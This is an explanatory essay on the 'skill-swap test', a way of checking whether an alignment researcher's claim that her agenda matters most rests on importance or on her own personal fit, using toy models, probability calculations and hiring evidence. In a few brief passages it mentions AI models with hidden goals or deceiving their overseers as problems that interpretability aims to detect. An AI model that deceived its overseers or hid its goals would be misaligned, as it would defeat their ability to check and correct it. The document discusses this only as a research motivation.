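# The skill-swap test: would you advise a differently skilled researcher to pursue your alignment agenda?

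## What the test asks

The skill-swap test is a question for researchers who say that their own line of work is the most important in their field: would they advise someone with different skills to take it up? Suppose a researcher in interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks, says that interpretability is what AI alignment needs most. A colleague asks what she would advise an equally able game theorist who also wants to help and has not yet chosen a project. She may recommend interpretability and explain why it is worth a change of career. Or she may recommend studying how AI systems bargain with one another. The second answer would be sensible advice, but it is odd to send an able person elsewhere if the field needs interpretability most.

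Her claim could mean that interpretability work would do more good than other work, whoever does it, or that it is the best thing for her to do, given what she knows and enjoys. People express both thoughts in nearly the same words. The test is meant to distinguish them by keeping the agenda the same and changing the person. It has no known single author, but its concepts are familiar from career advice.

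AI alignment is, loosely, the effort to make AI systems behave as people want them to. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguished three aims within it: making systems reliably do the tasks people give them, preventing their use from creating or worsening harmful social trends, and preventing very capable future systems from pursuing goals of their own against human interests. These aims can conflict. A researcher worried about misinformation will welcome work that makes language models invent fewer facts, while one worried about a takeover may see only a more competent system. So "what alignment needs most" is ambiguous until the speaker says which aim she means, and a game theorist with a different aim could reject her advice without disputing anything she believes about interpretability.

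An agenda is a sustained research programme, bigger than a project and smaller than a field, with a stated problem, methods and an account of how success would help. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's entry *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) shows the usual parts: a "theory of change" (researchers apply interpretability skills to concrete problems and get tools for monitoring and controlling models), a general approach, some researchers' names and an estimate of staff numbers.

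### Importance and personal fit

The importance of an agenda, written I(a), is how much one additional competent researcher's work on it would help, whoever that researcher is. Personal fit, F(a,p), is how productive person p would be on agenda a, compared with the other people likely to work on it. The definitions adapt those in 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?*, an article about jobs by an organisation that advises people on careers with social impact. The working formula is:

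value of person p on agenda a = I(a) × F(a,p)

A fit of 1 means that the person is as productive as the typical candidate, and a fit of 2 means twice as productive. 80,000 Hours offers the product as a rough guide to what it calls single-player advantage, the option in which a person has most impact if nobody else adjusts. (Comparative advantage, the option a person should take once a group divides its work, can differ.)

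The words "one additional" matter because the value of another researcher can depend on how many a field already has. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, said that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the mechanisms inside a network, had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. If the early researchers took the best problems, the next one adds less than they did. A researcher could therefore be right that interpretability has been crucial to alignment and still be wrong that the next able person should join.

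One can estimate something like I without considering any particular person. *Expert Survey* (2025), a study of priorities in technical AI reliability and security, had experts rate 105 research areas on importance and tractability, then multiplied the two ratings into a score of "promise". I is broader than the survey's "importance" because it has to include tractability. An additional researcher cannot help much with a problem on which nobody can make progress.

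Some researchers ask about importance and fit separately. In December 2025 the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up on complete reverse-engineering of networks in favour of problems closer to practical use. Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* explains that the team now starts with everything that might help artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) go well, and keeps what it considers critical. It asks only afterwards which of these problems suit interpretability researchers and can be studied on today's models. This is a good way for interpretability researchers to decide what to do, but it doesn't tell the game theorist what to work on. The team recognises this limit, and Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* leaves readers to work out their own comparative advantage.

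Not everyone thinks researchers should reason this way. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader argued that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will help, and gave the example of Newton or Darwin trying to predict the effects of a theory not yet invented. Another replied that most progress comes from modest improvements, and that anyone who thinks modest improvements can succeed should favour them. If the sceptic is right, I is nearly impossible to know for the deepest research, and any advice to the game theorist is partly a guess. But the same doubt applies to the interpretability researcher's opening claim, because anyone who says that an agenda matters most has already estimated I, however roughly.

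80,000 Hours defines fit by productivity "in the long-term", so a person who would be good after a year of study is not a poor fit. The definition is also relative, so an outsider's fit falls when stronger people start to join an agenda, even if the outsider hasn't changed. 80,000 Hours' *Personal fit* warns that gut-level motivation does not reliably predict success, but advises readers to treat its absence as a reason to hesitate. When Daniel Tan explained why he was leaving mechanistic interpretability after six months, he judged himself reasonably competent and named motivation as his biggest problem. He put this under the heading "Personal fit" and acknowledged that others remained optimistic about the field, so he seems to have recognized that his low F was not evidence of a low I.

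*Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides one rough measurement of how much fit varies between researchers, from AI research in general. In the study, a language model proposed one research direction for each of 24 researchers, eight each in efficient AI, medical AI and video understanding. A language model then scored how well each direction suited its intended recipient and the other 23 researchers. The score averages three things: whether the researcher could carry out the work, whether they could place it in the literature and defend it, and whether it would stretch them usefully. It fell from 0.765 for the intended recipient to 0.594 for the others. Ability to carry out the work dropped from 0.865 to 0.605 and ability to defend it from 0.845 to 0.583, while usefulness as a stretch hardly changed.

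These numbers are weak evidence about real productivity, because the model wrote each direction to suit its recipient, the researchers' profiles contained only a biography and publication titles, and nobody went on to do the research. Seven of the 23 others also worked in the recipient's own area, so the gap between an interpretability researcher and a game theorist may well be wider than the one measured. Xu and colleagues mainly add a distinction between doing research and defending it. For example, a game theorist could learn to run interpretability experiments fairly soon and still be unable to tell which results are new.

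### The procedure and its four answers

As a procedure, the test has four steps:

1. The researcher states the claim in full: which agenda matters most, among which alternatives, and for which aim.
2. The questioner describes a second person who has the same ability and the same aim, has different skills, and is free to choose.
3. The researcher says what that person should work on. An open question works better here than "would you recommend yours?", because a "no" then comes with the name of a rival agenda.
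4. The researcher gives a reason, and the questioner notes whether it concerns the agenda or the person.

The test includes a second person because we can learn so little from a researcher's own choice. In this invented example, the interpretability researcher has a fit of 1.5 for interpretability and 0.5 for research on cooperation between AI systems, which draws heavily on game theory. The game theorist has a fit of 0.8 for interpretability and 1.2 for cooperation, except in the last row of the table, where the fit for interpretability is only 0.2. Each cell gives the figure for interpretability first, then the one for cooperation.

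| Situation | Importance | Value of the interpretability researcher | Value of the game theorist | Best advice to the game theorist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability matters more | 10 / 6 | 15 / 3 | 8 / 7.2 | Interpretability |
| Cooperation matters more | 6 / 10 | 9 / 5 | 4.8 / 12 | Cooperation |
| Interpretability matters more, but the game theorist would do it badly | 10 / 6 | 15 / 3 | 2 / 7.2 | Cooperation |

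In every row, the interpretability researcher should stay where she is, and only her advice to the game theorist changes. Her choice to work on interpretability is therefore no evidence of whether it is the more important agenda.

A "yes" makes a claim about I and F together. She should recommend agenda a over agenda b to person q when

I(a) / I(b) > F(b,q) / F(a,q)

For the game theorist in the first row, the right-hand side is 1.2 / 0.8, or 1.5, so a speaker who recommends interpretability is committed to its being more than 1.5 times as important as cooperation. For a more usual candidate, a student who already likes looking inside networks, the right-hand side would be below 1, and the speaker could say "yes" while believing that interpretability was less important than cooperation. The test therefore works best with a person whose skills suit a different agenda from the speaker's.

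Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came close to a "yes" in April 2025. His essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* called interpretability a promising bet for scientists in other fields, especially neuroscientists, because it is easier to get data from artificial networks than from brains. This advice is for people with different training, so it rests on more than personal fit. But neuroscientists already have related skills, so recommending interpretability to them commits him to less than recommending it to game theorists would. He ranked it above new model releases, which doesn't show that he would rank it above other alignment agendas. Anthropic was also hiring, which may have influenced his advice.

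If she says "no, because they would do it badly", she is making a claim only about F, as in the last row of the table. She can still claim that interpretability is the most important agenda, but her advice doesn't support that claim, which now needs another argument.

"No, because something else matters more" is a claim about I, and it contradicts what she said at the start. She now holds that I(cooperation) is greater than I(interpretability), so her reason for staying in interpretability has to be her own fit. That is a legitimate reason, since in the middle row of the table she produces 9 by staying and 5 by moving. But she can no longer say that interpretability is what alignment needs most.

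The remaining answer is "yes, but only after retraining". Someone who gives it thinks that the game theorist's fit is low now but would rise with study, and that interpretability is important enough to make up for the lost time. Treat the values in the last row as yearly, and suppose two years of study, in which the game theorist produces nothing, would raise the fit for interpretability from 0.2 to 1. Over ten years, retraining yields 10 × 1 × 8 = 80, against 6 × 1.2 × 10 = 72 for going straight into cooperation. Over five years it yields 30 against 36. The break-even point is a little over seven years, so the answer depends on how much time the researcher thinks there is. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wants its work to prove useful within about ten years, and particularly values work that does so in two to five. The game theorist should retrain if the horizon is ten years but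 not if it is two to five, although I and F are the same in both cases.

### Three meanings of "differently skilled"

The test is easy to misunderstand, because "someone without your skills" can describe quite different people.

"Differently skilled" may describe someone who lacks the skills now, such as an able student who has never trained a network. The student's present fit is low for almost any agenda, and their long-term fit is unknown. The natural reply is "Yes, but only after retraining". But a student has to train for something anyway, so they give up much less than an established game theorist would. The student's choice of what to learn depends heavily on I.

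It may instead mean someone who could not acquire the skills, however long they tried. F then stays near zero, and the researcher would answer "no, because they would do it badly" however important her agenda was. Asking about such a person is therefore close to useless as a test.

The opening case uses the phrase differently, to mean someone equally able but trained in another field. This is the most informative version, because it holds general ability fixed and changes only the training. (A purer version would imagine a neutral researcher, equally good at every agenda, which removes fit from the question.) Someone trained in another field usually still has some of the relevant skills. Google DeepMind's team counts among its strengths experience with model internals, the ability to investigate in depth why a model behaved as it did, and practice in testing hypotheses where nobody knows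 the right answer. The team concedes that the last of these is hardly unique to interpretability. An economist who runs bargaining games in a laboratory would have a good deal of that practice, and a mathematician who proves theorems about equilibria perhaps less. Neither would have worked with model internals. Both are game theorists, but the same adviser could reasonably tell one to retrain and the other not to.

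The questioner and the researcher can misunderstand each other if they have different people in mind. The questioner means a capable person from another field. If the researcher instead pictures someone who could never do the work, she will say no. The questioner then concludes that she doesn't really believe in her agenda, when she only said that some people would be bad at it.

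## The case for the test: claims of importance that rest on fit

Suppose they do have the same person in mind, an able game theorist who could learn interpretability, and the researcher still recommends something else. She may have a good explanation, or she may never have had much reason to think interpretability the most important agenda. She may have been good at the work and enjoyed it, and after a few years come to mistake that for a judgement about what alignment needs. Her statement would then be a disguised fit claim, a statement that an agenda is important when the speaker's real reason is that she is good at it or enjoys it.

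We should expect many claims about an agenda's importance to rest on the researcher's fit with it, because the agenda that matters most will usually not be the one that suits her best. If she says that hers is both, the coincidence needs explaining, and an easy way to start is to ask whether she would advise a researcher with different skills to pursue it.

### Why one agenda is seldom best on both counts

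Gregory Lewis imagined a conversation about charity in *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* (2016). Oliver argues that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor says she is mainly interested in human welfare, Oliver answers that the opera is best for that too. Lewis, a doctor writing for people who want their money and careers to do as much good as possible, thought Eleanor should be suspicious.

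Lewis starts from a scatterplot of options scored on two measures, such as benefit to the arts and benefit to welfare. The option that scores highest on one measure is very unlikely to score highest on the other if the measures are unrelated, but certain to if they are perfectly correlated. Most pairs of measures lie somewhere in between, which Lewis calls weak convergence. For example, people who run fast also tend to throw far, but the best runner is seldom the best thrower.

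One reason is trade-offs at the extremes. An elite runner trains for running at the expense of throwing, so the two abilities can be correlated in the general population but not among champions.

Chance would separate the winners even without trade-offs. In *Why the tails come apart*, Lewis (2015) used a toy model in which wealth depends equally and independently on intelligence and conscientiousness. More intelligence always helps, but the most intelligent person will probably not be the richest. To put rough numbers on the model, the most intelligent of 1,000 people will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above average in intelligence. About 22 others will be at least 2 above average, and each has about a one in nine chance of also being at least 1.2 above average in conscientiousness. If the most intelligent person has only average conscientiousness, two or three people will probably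 be at least as rich as her.

The number of options matters a great deal. With just two options, and two normally distributed measures whose correlation is r, the probability that the same option wins on both is

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

which comes to two in three when r is 0.5. As the list of options grows, the probability falls towards zero for any correlation short of a perfect one.

Here the options are alignment agendas, and the measures are importance and one researcher's personal fit. The two are probably correlated a little, since people work harder on what they think matters. There are also trade-offs, since agendas that suit common skills are the most likely to be crowded. Otherwise, the relationship between them is a matter of chance, because the researcher's education wasn't guaranteed to prepare her for the most important problem in a field that may hardly have existed when she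 was a student.

Importance, as defined here, is the same for every researcher, while fit varies. If ten researchers with different agendas each say that their own agenda matters most for the same aim, at least nine of them are wrong, although all ten may be right about which agenda suits them.

Lewis lists three conditions that make a shared winner less surprising:

- **There are few options.** If only two agendas were worth considering, the same one would often win on both counts. But the *Expert Survey* had 105 research areas to rate.
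- **The two measures are closely correlated.** Nobody is astonished when the best runner over 100 metres also wins over 200.
- **The scores are very widely spread.** If a few options score far above all the others, the leader has fewer close rivals who could overtake it on the other measure.

The correlation could be strong for a legitimate reason. *Why the tails (sometimes) don't come apart* discusses people who reach the top of several fields, such as Arnold Schwarzenegger, whose fame as a bodybuilder got him film roles and whose fame as an actor helped him become a governor. Extremes can coincide when one causes the other. Similarly, a researcher might first conclude that interpretability matters most and then spend five years becoming good at it. The agenda that fits her best would then also be the one she considers most important, and the match would not be suspicious. So Lewis's argument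 is strongest against people who had the skills before the belief.

It also has little force against modest claims. Lewis finds it suspect to say that a vegan diet is best for animals, the environment, health and taste all at once, but not to say that it is best for animals and generally better for health and the environment. Similarly, a researcher can say that interpretability is one of the more valuable agendas and happens to suit her. An option will often score well on two weakly correlated measures, so the match needs explaining only if she claims that interpretability is the most valuable agenda.

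### Beliefs that change while plans stay the same

We can have good reason to suspect claims of importance in general without knowing whether this researcher's claim is a disguised claim about fit. Lewis suggests looking for cases where a person changes their mind about a large question but keeps the plans that depended on the old answer and finds new reasons for them. His main cases are donors who come to believe that the far future matters overwhelmingly, then conclude that the charities they already supported, for animals or for the global poor, are the best way to improve it.

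An interpretability researcher might say she reverse-engineers networks because a complete description would let people check a model for hidden goals. If she then decides that a complete description is out of reach, her plans should change in some way. If she instead continues the same experiments and explains that they train new researchers and may help with debugging, the new reasons could be true, but she probably wasn't relying on the original one.

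Google DeepMind's interpretability team, by contrast, changed its projects when it changed its aim. It stayed within interpretability, but it said openly that its members' skills were part of the reason, so staying is not a sign that it was presenting fit as importance.

Lewis also noticed that donors who make these defences tend to stop too early. The donor shows that the old plan has some benefit by the new standard, then adds that any direct attempt to meet that standard would be speculative. But the benefit of the old plan is speculative too, and nobody has compared it with the direct attempt. An alignment researcher who defends her agenda this way would still need to compare it with at least one rival. The skill-swap test requires that comparison, because she can't advise the game theorist without thinking about what else the game theorist could do.

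He also proposes a check that applies within an agenda. If animal charities were valuable mainly for their effect on the far future, donors should favour the ones with the largest such effect, and these would probably not be the ones that help animals most today. Yet donors who adopt this rationale usually recommend the same charities as before. An interpretability researcher who adopts a new account of why interpretability matters should likewise favour somewhat different projects.

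### How fit comes to look like importance

People sometimes argue openly from fit to importance. *Personal fit is different from the thing that you already like*, a draft on a forum for effective altruists, describes an event for newcomers to the movement. Many planned to work on a problem they already cared about, such as climate change or gender equality. They reasoned that their personal fit was good because they had studied the problem and felt motivated, and that working on it must therefore be the most useful thing they could do. The writer suspects that many of them overestimated their fit, underestimated how much careers differ in impact, or were motivated by a particular cause rather than by doing the most good.

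One commenter there argued more generally that people reasoning towards a conclusion they like look for a quantity in the argument that is vague, or that only they can claim to know, and estimate it as high as they can. Personal fit is easy to inflate this way because it is hard to contradict people about what they are good at. The skill-swap test helps here because the interpretability researcher has little reason to exaggerate the game theorist's talent for interpretability, and the game theorist can correct her if she does.

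Other commenters defended the newcomers on the grounds that motivation makes people work better and for longer, and that a reluctant convert to AI safety would have to compete with people who find the subject fascinating. This is a fair defence of the newcomers' plans, but it doesn't support the further belief that climate change or gender equality is where the next person would do the most good. Another commenter said that people who do mechanistic interpretability because they already liked it seldom hear this criticism.

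A common worry on AI risk forums is that people who love mathematics have concluded, rather conveniently, that the way to save the world is to think about mathematics. The coincidence deserves some suspicion, but people can easily take that suspicion too far. Someone who distrusts the mathematicians because the conclusion suits them may also distrust worried people with no technical training because they don't know enough. If expertise and the lack of it both count against a belief, nobody can hold it respectably, and the suspicion is no longer evidence against it.

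Fit can also shape researchers' judgements of importance when they have no wish to believe something convenient. In a 1964 passage that Weick quotes, the philosopher Abraham Kaplan observed that scientists tend to formulate problems so that solving them takes the techniques they are good at. He called this the law of the instrument. *Give a Small Boy a Hammer* (Marshall, 2011) includes a longer extract with Kaplan's example of selecting trainee pilots, in which one psychologist would interview the candidates in depth, another would give them projective tests, and a third would do statistics on questionnaires.

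An interpretability researcher who thinks of alignment as finding out what a network is really computing will see interpretability as central to it, and a game theorist who thinks of it as getting many AI systems to cooperate will see game theory as just as central. The skill-swap test is poor at catching this kind of error, because a researcher who sees the whole problem in terms of her own methods will sincerely recommend them to everyone, even if another agenda is more important. The test works on people who have a broader view of the field than their stated claim suggests and who would use that view when advising somebody else.

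### How much an answer should move us

A calculation with invented numbers shows what the test could add. Suppose a field has ten agendas, one of which is the most important, and 1,000 researchers are spread evenly among them. Before any of them speaks, the probability that a given researcher works on the most important agenda is 10%.

Suppose next that a researcher calls their own agenda the most important with probability 0.95 if it is, and 0.6 if it isn't. The 0.6 could arise without dishonesty, because many people will have framed the problem around their own skills, and conference organisers invite people to speak up for the agenda they work on. Of the 100 researchers on the most important agenda, 95 make the claim, and so do 540 of the other 900. Hearing the claim therefore only raises the probability that a researcher is on the most important agenda from 10% to 95 in 635, or about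 15%.

Suppose we now ask the 635 whether they would recommend their agenda to an equally able outsider, and they say yes with probability 0.8 if the agenda is the most important and 0.3 if it isn't. Then 76 people who are right about their agenda and 162 who are wrong say yes, so a yes raises the probability that the agenda is the most important to about 32%. The remaining 19 who are right and 378 who are wrong say no, so a no lowers it to about 5%.

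The answer is therefore more informative than the original claim, whether the researcher passes or fails the test. But someone who claims that their agenda matters most and then passes is still wrong about two-thirds of the time.

These results depend heavily on the two rates in the last step. The table varies only those rates, so each row starts from 15%.

| What the researchers are like | Yes, if the agenda is the most important | Yes, if it is not | Probability after a yes | Probability after a no |
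|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.8 | 0.3 | 32% | 5% |
| Candid about rival agendas | 0.8 | 0.1 | 58% | 4% |
| Keen to recruit for their own agenda | 0.8 | 0.7 | 17% | 10% |
| Working on agendas that few outsiders could join | 0.3 | 0.2 | 21% | 13% |

What matters is the ratio between the rates. In the form of odds,

odds after the answer = odds before × P(answer, if most important) / P(answer, if not)

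In the first row, a yes multiplies the odds by 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7, and a no multiplies them by 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.29. If the two rates of yes were equal, the answer would not change the odds. When researchers recommend their own work to almost everybody, both ratios are close to 1 and the answer is nearly useless. The same is true when outsiders could hardly ever do the work, because researchers will then often say no even when their agenda really is the more important.

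If researchers on the other nine agendas claimed to have the most important one with probability 0.1 instead of 0.6, the claim alone would raise the starting figure from 10% to about 51%, and we would need a test much less. The number of agendas also matters, as in Lewis's condition about the number of options. With three agendas instead of ten, the starting figure would be 33%, the claim would raise it to 44%, and a yes would then raise it to 68%.

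The calculation requires choosing rates for the particular speaker, and two reasonable people could choose quite different ones. Multiplying the ratios from several researchers on the same agenda can also overstate the evidence. People who trained together and read the same papers are likely to give the same answer for the same reasons, so the fifth yes adds much less evidence than the first.

### What a failed test establishes

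A researcher fails the test when she would advise a differently skilled researcher to work on something else, and that person's lack of fit doesn't explain the advice. The reason she gave for her own choice was therefore not the real one. She said she works on interpretability because alignment needs it most, but she doesn't apply that belief when advising someone else. She may have given that reason sincerely and be surprised by her own answer.

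This matters because other people act on her stated reason. A student who hears that interpretability is what alignment needs most will see a reason to join, and a funder will see a reason to fund more of it. Neither would draw the same conclusion if they heard that she is good at interpretability and likes it. Her real reason also determines what could change her mind. Evidence that another agenda matters more should move someone who chose interpretability for its importance, but it may have no effect on someone who chose it because she enjoys looking inside networks.

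A failed test doesn't show that interpretability is unimportant. In the calculation, a no lowered the probability to 5%, and the entire drop came from assuming that people on the most important agenda would usually recommend it. A failed test also doesn't show that she should leave her job, since her own fit may still be a good reason to stay, and she can change what she says about the job without leaving it.

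Lewis is careful on this point. Oliver could be biased about the opera and still be right, and dismissing his arguments because of where they came from would be a fallacy. But he doesn't think we should ignore the source either. If a Christian apologist presents the evidence for God, we should expect her to have selected it, and should be somewhat less persuaded than her arguments alone would make us. For an alignment agenda, this means that a failed test should reduce our trust in the researcher's overall verdict much more than our trust in an argument we can check for ourselves. If she has explained how interpretability would expose a deceptive model, the explanation is as good as it was before anyone asked her about game theorists. (She may also know things about her field that outsiders don't, and Lewis offers some ways of telling such knowledge from bias.)

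Lewis advises Eleanor to keep talking to Oliver, partly because she may be mistaken about his bias and partly because a biased person can still tell her something useful. He is less keen on her accusing Oliver of bias. Almost anyone can be accused of some bias, so Oliver could accuse her in return, and he can always say that he took up the opera only after an honest comparison. It is more polite to ask Oliver what he would advise someone else to support, and the question gives him a chance to notice the problem himself. Lewis admits that he once made the same kind of argument for global poverty charities. He is also fairly confident that he didn't decide to stay in medicine on the merits, though he thinks the decision might turn out well anyway.

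## The objection that agendas need particular expertise

A surgeon may believe that surgery does more good than anything else in the hospital and still advise a lawyer to work in the legal department, because the lawyer isn't trained to operate. This advice wouldn't suggest that she doubts the value of surgery. An interpretability researcher who advises a game theorist to study cooperation between AI systems may be in the same position. Her work may require years of practice with the internals of neural networks, and the game theorist has spent those years developing other skills.

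A partial answer is to ask the researcher for her reason and disregard a "no" based on the other person's abilities. This works for the lawyer, who would be hopeless at surgery. It works less well for a game theorist who would be passable at interpretability and much better at cooperation. The researcher's advice then depends on both the agenda's importance and the game theorist's fit for it, and she may not know how much each contributed.

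### The same advice from opposite beliefs

Suppose she has a fit of 0.9 for interpretability and 0.3 for cooperation, and the game theorist has the reverse. Suppose also that interpretability has an importance of 10 and cooperation 8. If output is fit times importance, she would produce 9 in interpretability and 2.4 in cooperation, while the game theorist would produce 3 in interpretability and 7.2 in cooperation. She should therefore recommend cooperation to the game theorist. This is a false no, because her own agenda is the more important one.

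If the importance of interpretability drops to 5 and nothing else changes, she still does best in interpretability, where she would produce 4.5, compared with 2.4 in cooperation. The game theorist would produce 1.5 in interpretability and 7.2 in cooperation, so she again recommends cooperation. Cooperation is now clearly the more important agenda, but neither her own choice nor her advice has changed.

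The result doesn't depend on the exact numbers. The game theorist is three times as good at cooperation as at interpretability, so cooperation is the right advice unless interpretability is more than three times as important. The interpretability researcher is three times as good at interpretability as at cooperation, so she should stay unless interpretability is less than a third as important. Between those limits, both should follow their skills. If she answers "no", the questioner learns only that she thinks interpretability is less than three times as important as cooperation, which is compatible with almost anything she might have claimed.

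Asking for her reason doesn't help much, because in both cases she can truthfully reply that the game theorist would do better work on cooperation. In the second case she also believes that cooperation matters more, but she doesn't need to say so, and she may not realise she believes it if she has never compared the two agendas.

So the objection succeeds against anyone who treats a "no" by itself as an admission of bias, but it doesn't support the claim that interpretability matters most. We accept the surgeon's view of surgery because surgery saves patients who would otherwise die, regardless of what she would advise lawyers to do. No alignment agenda has a comparable record yet.

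### A researcher who is equally good at both

The obvious repair is to have her advise a neutral researcher, with a fit of 0.6 for both agendas, so that her advice follows her beliefs about importance. If interpretability has an importance of 10 and cooperation 8, the neutral researcher would produce 6 in interpretability and 4.8 in cooperation, and she should recommend interpretability. If the importance of interpretability is 5, the figures are 3 and 4.8, and she should recommend cooperation.

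Such a person may be hard to imagine. Fit is relative, so someone who knows equal amounts about interpretability and game theory is neutral only if they rank equally high among the candidates for each. A physicist who has done neither might come close. The researcher's younger self probably wouldn't, since she presumably already had whatever drew her to interpretability.

An approximately neutral person is good enough for many purposes. Suppose the researcher unknowingly pictures someone better suited to her own field, with a fit of 0.7 for interpretability and 0.5 for cooperation. If the agendas have importances of 5 and 8, this person would produce 3.5 in interpretability and 4 in cooperation, so the researcher still correctly recommends cooperation. If the importances are 6 and 8, the figures are 4.2 and 4, and she wrongly recommends interpretability. The two fits differ by a factor of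 1.4, so this bias can change her advice only when the agendas' importances differ by less than that.

A more serious difficulty is that the question is now very close to the original claim. Anyone who says that interpretability is the most important agenda has more or less said that a neutral researcher should work on it. The person answering still has to estimate the importance of both agendas, and she knows one far better than the other. If she sincerely overrates interpretability, she will also recommend it to the neutral researcher. The repair prevents a misreading of her answer but gives her no new information about cooperation, whereas a real game theorist could at least tell her what people in that field are working on.

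For this reason it seems better to ask about both people than to replace one with the other. If she sends the game theorist to cooperation and the neutral researcher to interpretability, her first answer was based on fit and doesn't contradict her claim about importance. If she sends both to cooperation, she has contradicted that claim, and she can't explain the contradiction by anybody's training.

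### Advising a beginner and funding a specialist

The surgeon has easier ways to show that she values surgery. She could encourage a bright teenager to go to medical school, or argue that the hospital's next hire should be a surgeon rather than another lawyer. Both have equivalents in alignment, and neither requires imagining someone with an odd mixture of talents.

A beginner has no established skills to waste, but some agendas take longer to learn than others. Suppose the adviser's agenda has an importance of 10 and takes two years to learn, the rival has an importance of 8 and takes one year, and a beginner would reach a fit of 0.6 in either. Over T years, the beginner would produce 6 × (T − 2) in the adviser's agenda and 4.8 × (T − 1) in the rival. These are equal when T is six. An adviser who expects the important work to be over in five years should therefore say no, even though she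 considers her own agenda more important, so the beginner version can also produce a false no.

She may also say no because she doubts the beginner will find a place. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many AI safety research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, though it projects that between 2,000 and 2,500 people will finish such programmes in 2026. Discouraging a beginner because of those odds isn't a judgement about the agenda. The questioner can remove this worry by telling her to assume the beginner gets in.

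In the funding version, she has a grant that will pay for one more specialist in either field, and each candidate has a fit of 0.9 for their own field. The table adds this case to the others, and each cell gives the figure for interpretability first.

| Who would do the work | Fit | Value if importance is 10 / 8 | Value if importance is 5 / 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The interpretability researcher | 0.9 / 0.3 | 9 / 2.4 | 4.5 / 2.4 |
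| The game theorist | 0.3 / 0.9 | 3 / 7.2 | 1.5 / 7.2 |
| A neutral researcher | 0.6 / 0.6 | 6 / 4.8 | 3 / 4.8 |
| A specialist hired in either field | 0.9 / 0.9 | 9 / 7.2 | 4.5 / 7.2 |

The better option depends on importance only in the last two rows. The funding version has the advantage of involving real people and a kind of choice that funders make all the time. It also works for agendas that almost nobody can join, because the money goes to someone who already has the skills.

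The main weakness of her answer is self-interest. A grant for interpretability would go to people who cite her papers and may hire her students, while recommending a game theorist benefits her very little. I would put more weight on her answer if the money were going to a group she has no connection with. Costs can also differ, since one specialist may need far more computing than the other, and a grant won't help if the right specialist doesn't exist.

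### What research groups ask for

The false no is a serious problem only if the gaps in fit are large, and the people best placed to describe those gaps have a motive to exaggerate them. A researcher who claims that hardly anyone else could do her work can explain away every "no" and also make the work sound more impressive. Job advertisements are a useful check because the people who write them have to work with whoever they hire.

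The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, is looking for a mathematical way to explain what neural networks do. According to its entry on the website of MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, applicants should have a strong mathematical background, and most projects are theoretical. But ARC is keen to hire people with a background in mathematics, theoretical computer science or machine learning even if they haven't worked on alignment. Most of its team started as visiting researchers, typically for ten weeks, and ARC says most successful candidates have a strong theoretical background, for example in physics. A game theorist who proves theorems about equilibria might therefore do better there than one who runs bargaining experiments.

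Timaeus, which applies a mathematical account of learning called singular learning theory to neural networks, was recruiting until January 2026. It expected applicants to have some familiarity with its research but did not require in-depth knowledge of the theory. Both groups seem to want broad technical ability and to expect newcomers to learn the agenda after they arrive. However, these are the minimum requirements for applying, and the people hired may know much more.

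In late 2025 John Teichman asked a wider range of employers what they lack, interviewing 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS, mostly about technical work. MATS emphasises the shortage of senior people who can supervise others. Organisations without enough of them hire only researchers who need little supervision, and turn away promising juniors they could otherwise have trained. Research taste was perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to teach. It is the ability to pick a promising direction, keep a project to a sensible size and decide what to do next without constant guidance. Frontier AI companies also wanted people who could navigate large production codebases, which outsiders rarely get to practise on.

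Research management is also a substantial bottleneck, according to 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), which draws on a conversation with Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS. Research managers need some familiarity with the research, but also management experience and skill with people. A researcher could therefore advise an experienced manager to join her agenda but never to run an experiment on it.

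Knowledge of one particular agenda is only a small part of what these employers lack. An experienced scientist from another field may already have much of the rest, although research taste may not transfer as well as employers would hope. So "they don't have the expertise" is a weaker excuse when the other person is an established researcher than when they are a student. This evidence is fairly weak, because MATS presents its report as a synthesis of impressions, and employers were describing whom they could use, not who would help alignment most.

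Some agendas require qualities that no job advertisement could specify. TsviBT's *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* is for people who want to work out how to design an artificial general intelligence that does what humans would want. TsviBT, who worked on this for about a decade, thinks that researchers who stick to tidy mathematical or empirical questions will miss the hard part. He says they need to question their own concepts, including what a value or a concept is, and doubt their favourite ideas until they see why those ideas must fail. He warns readers that they may not be suited to the work.

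This may all be true, but an outsider can't easily check it, and a requirement nobody can check would protect an agenda from the skill-swap test indefinitely. TsviBT doesn't use the requirement that way. He says he doesn't especially think his readers should try, because the problem is so hard and because stopping research that makes AI more capable is more important. The second reason would apply to a reader with any skills.

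### Requirements that people imagine

Newcomers can also think they need expertise that they don't. One alignment researcher complained in an online discussion about the influence of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for work on decision theory and logic. He wrote that people without the technical skill for that work felt they had to learn a great deal of mathematics before they could do anything relevant to alignment. He had mentored three such people, and had to persuade them that they didn't need very advanced mathematics unless they wanted to do very specific things. He was writing in frustration, and a defender of MIRI disputed his account of its attitude to experiments.

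These newcomers could have picked up the idea that they had to study mathematics from seeing which work carried prestige, even if nobody at MIRI told them so. Either way, someone who came to believe this as a student may later give a game theorist the same advice in good faith.

Alex Turner's *Looking back on my alignment PhD* explains why he studied analysis, geometry and topology. He partly wanted the answers, but he also felt he was in debt until he knew as much as the thinkers he admired. A list of prerequisites gave him a clear way to improve, and he would have felt adrift without one, so the list served a purpose for him that had little to do with alignment. He also believes he stayed too long with familiar problems because proving new theorems felt good.

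In a reply, another researcher admitted that he had spent time on science mainly because it was exciting, when applied mathematics and computer science would probably have been more useful per hour. He separated what suited him from what the work required, and he would let a young person who shared his enthusiasm study some science but didn't want to push it on people who were indifferent to it.

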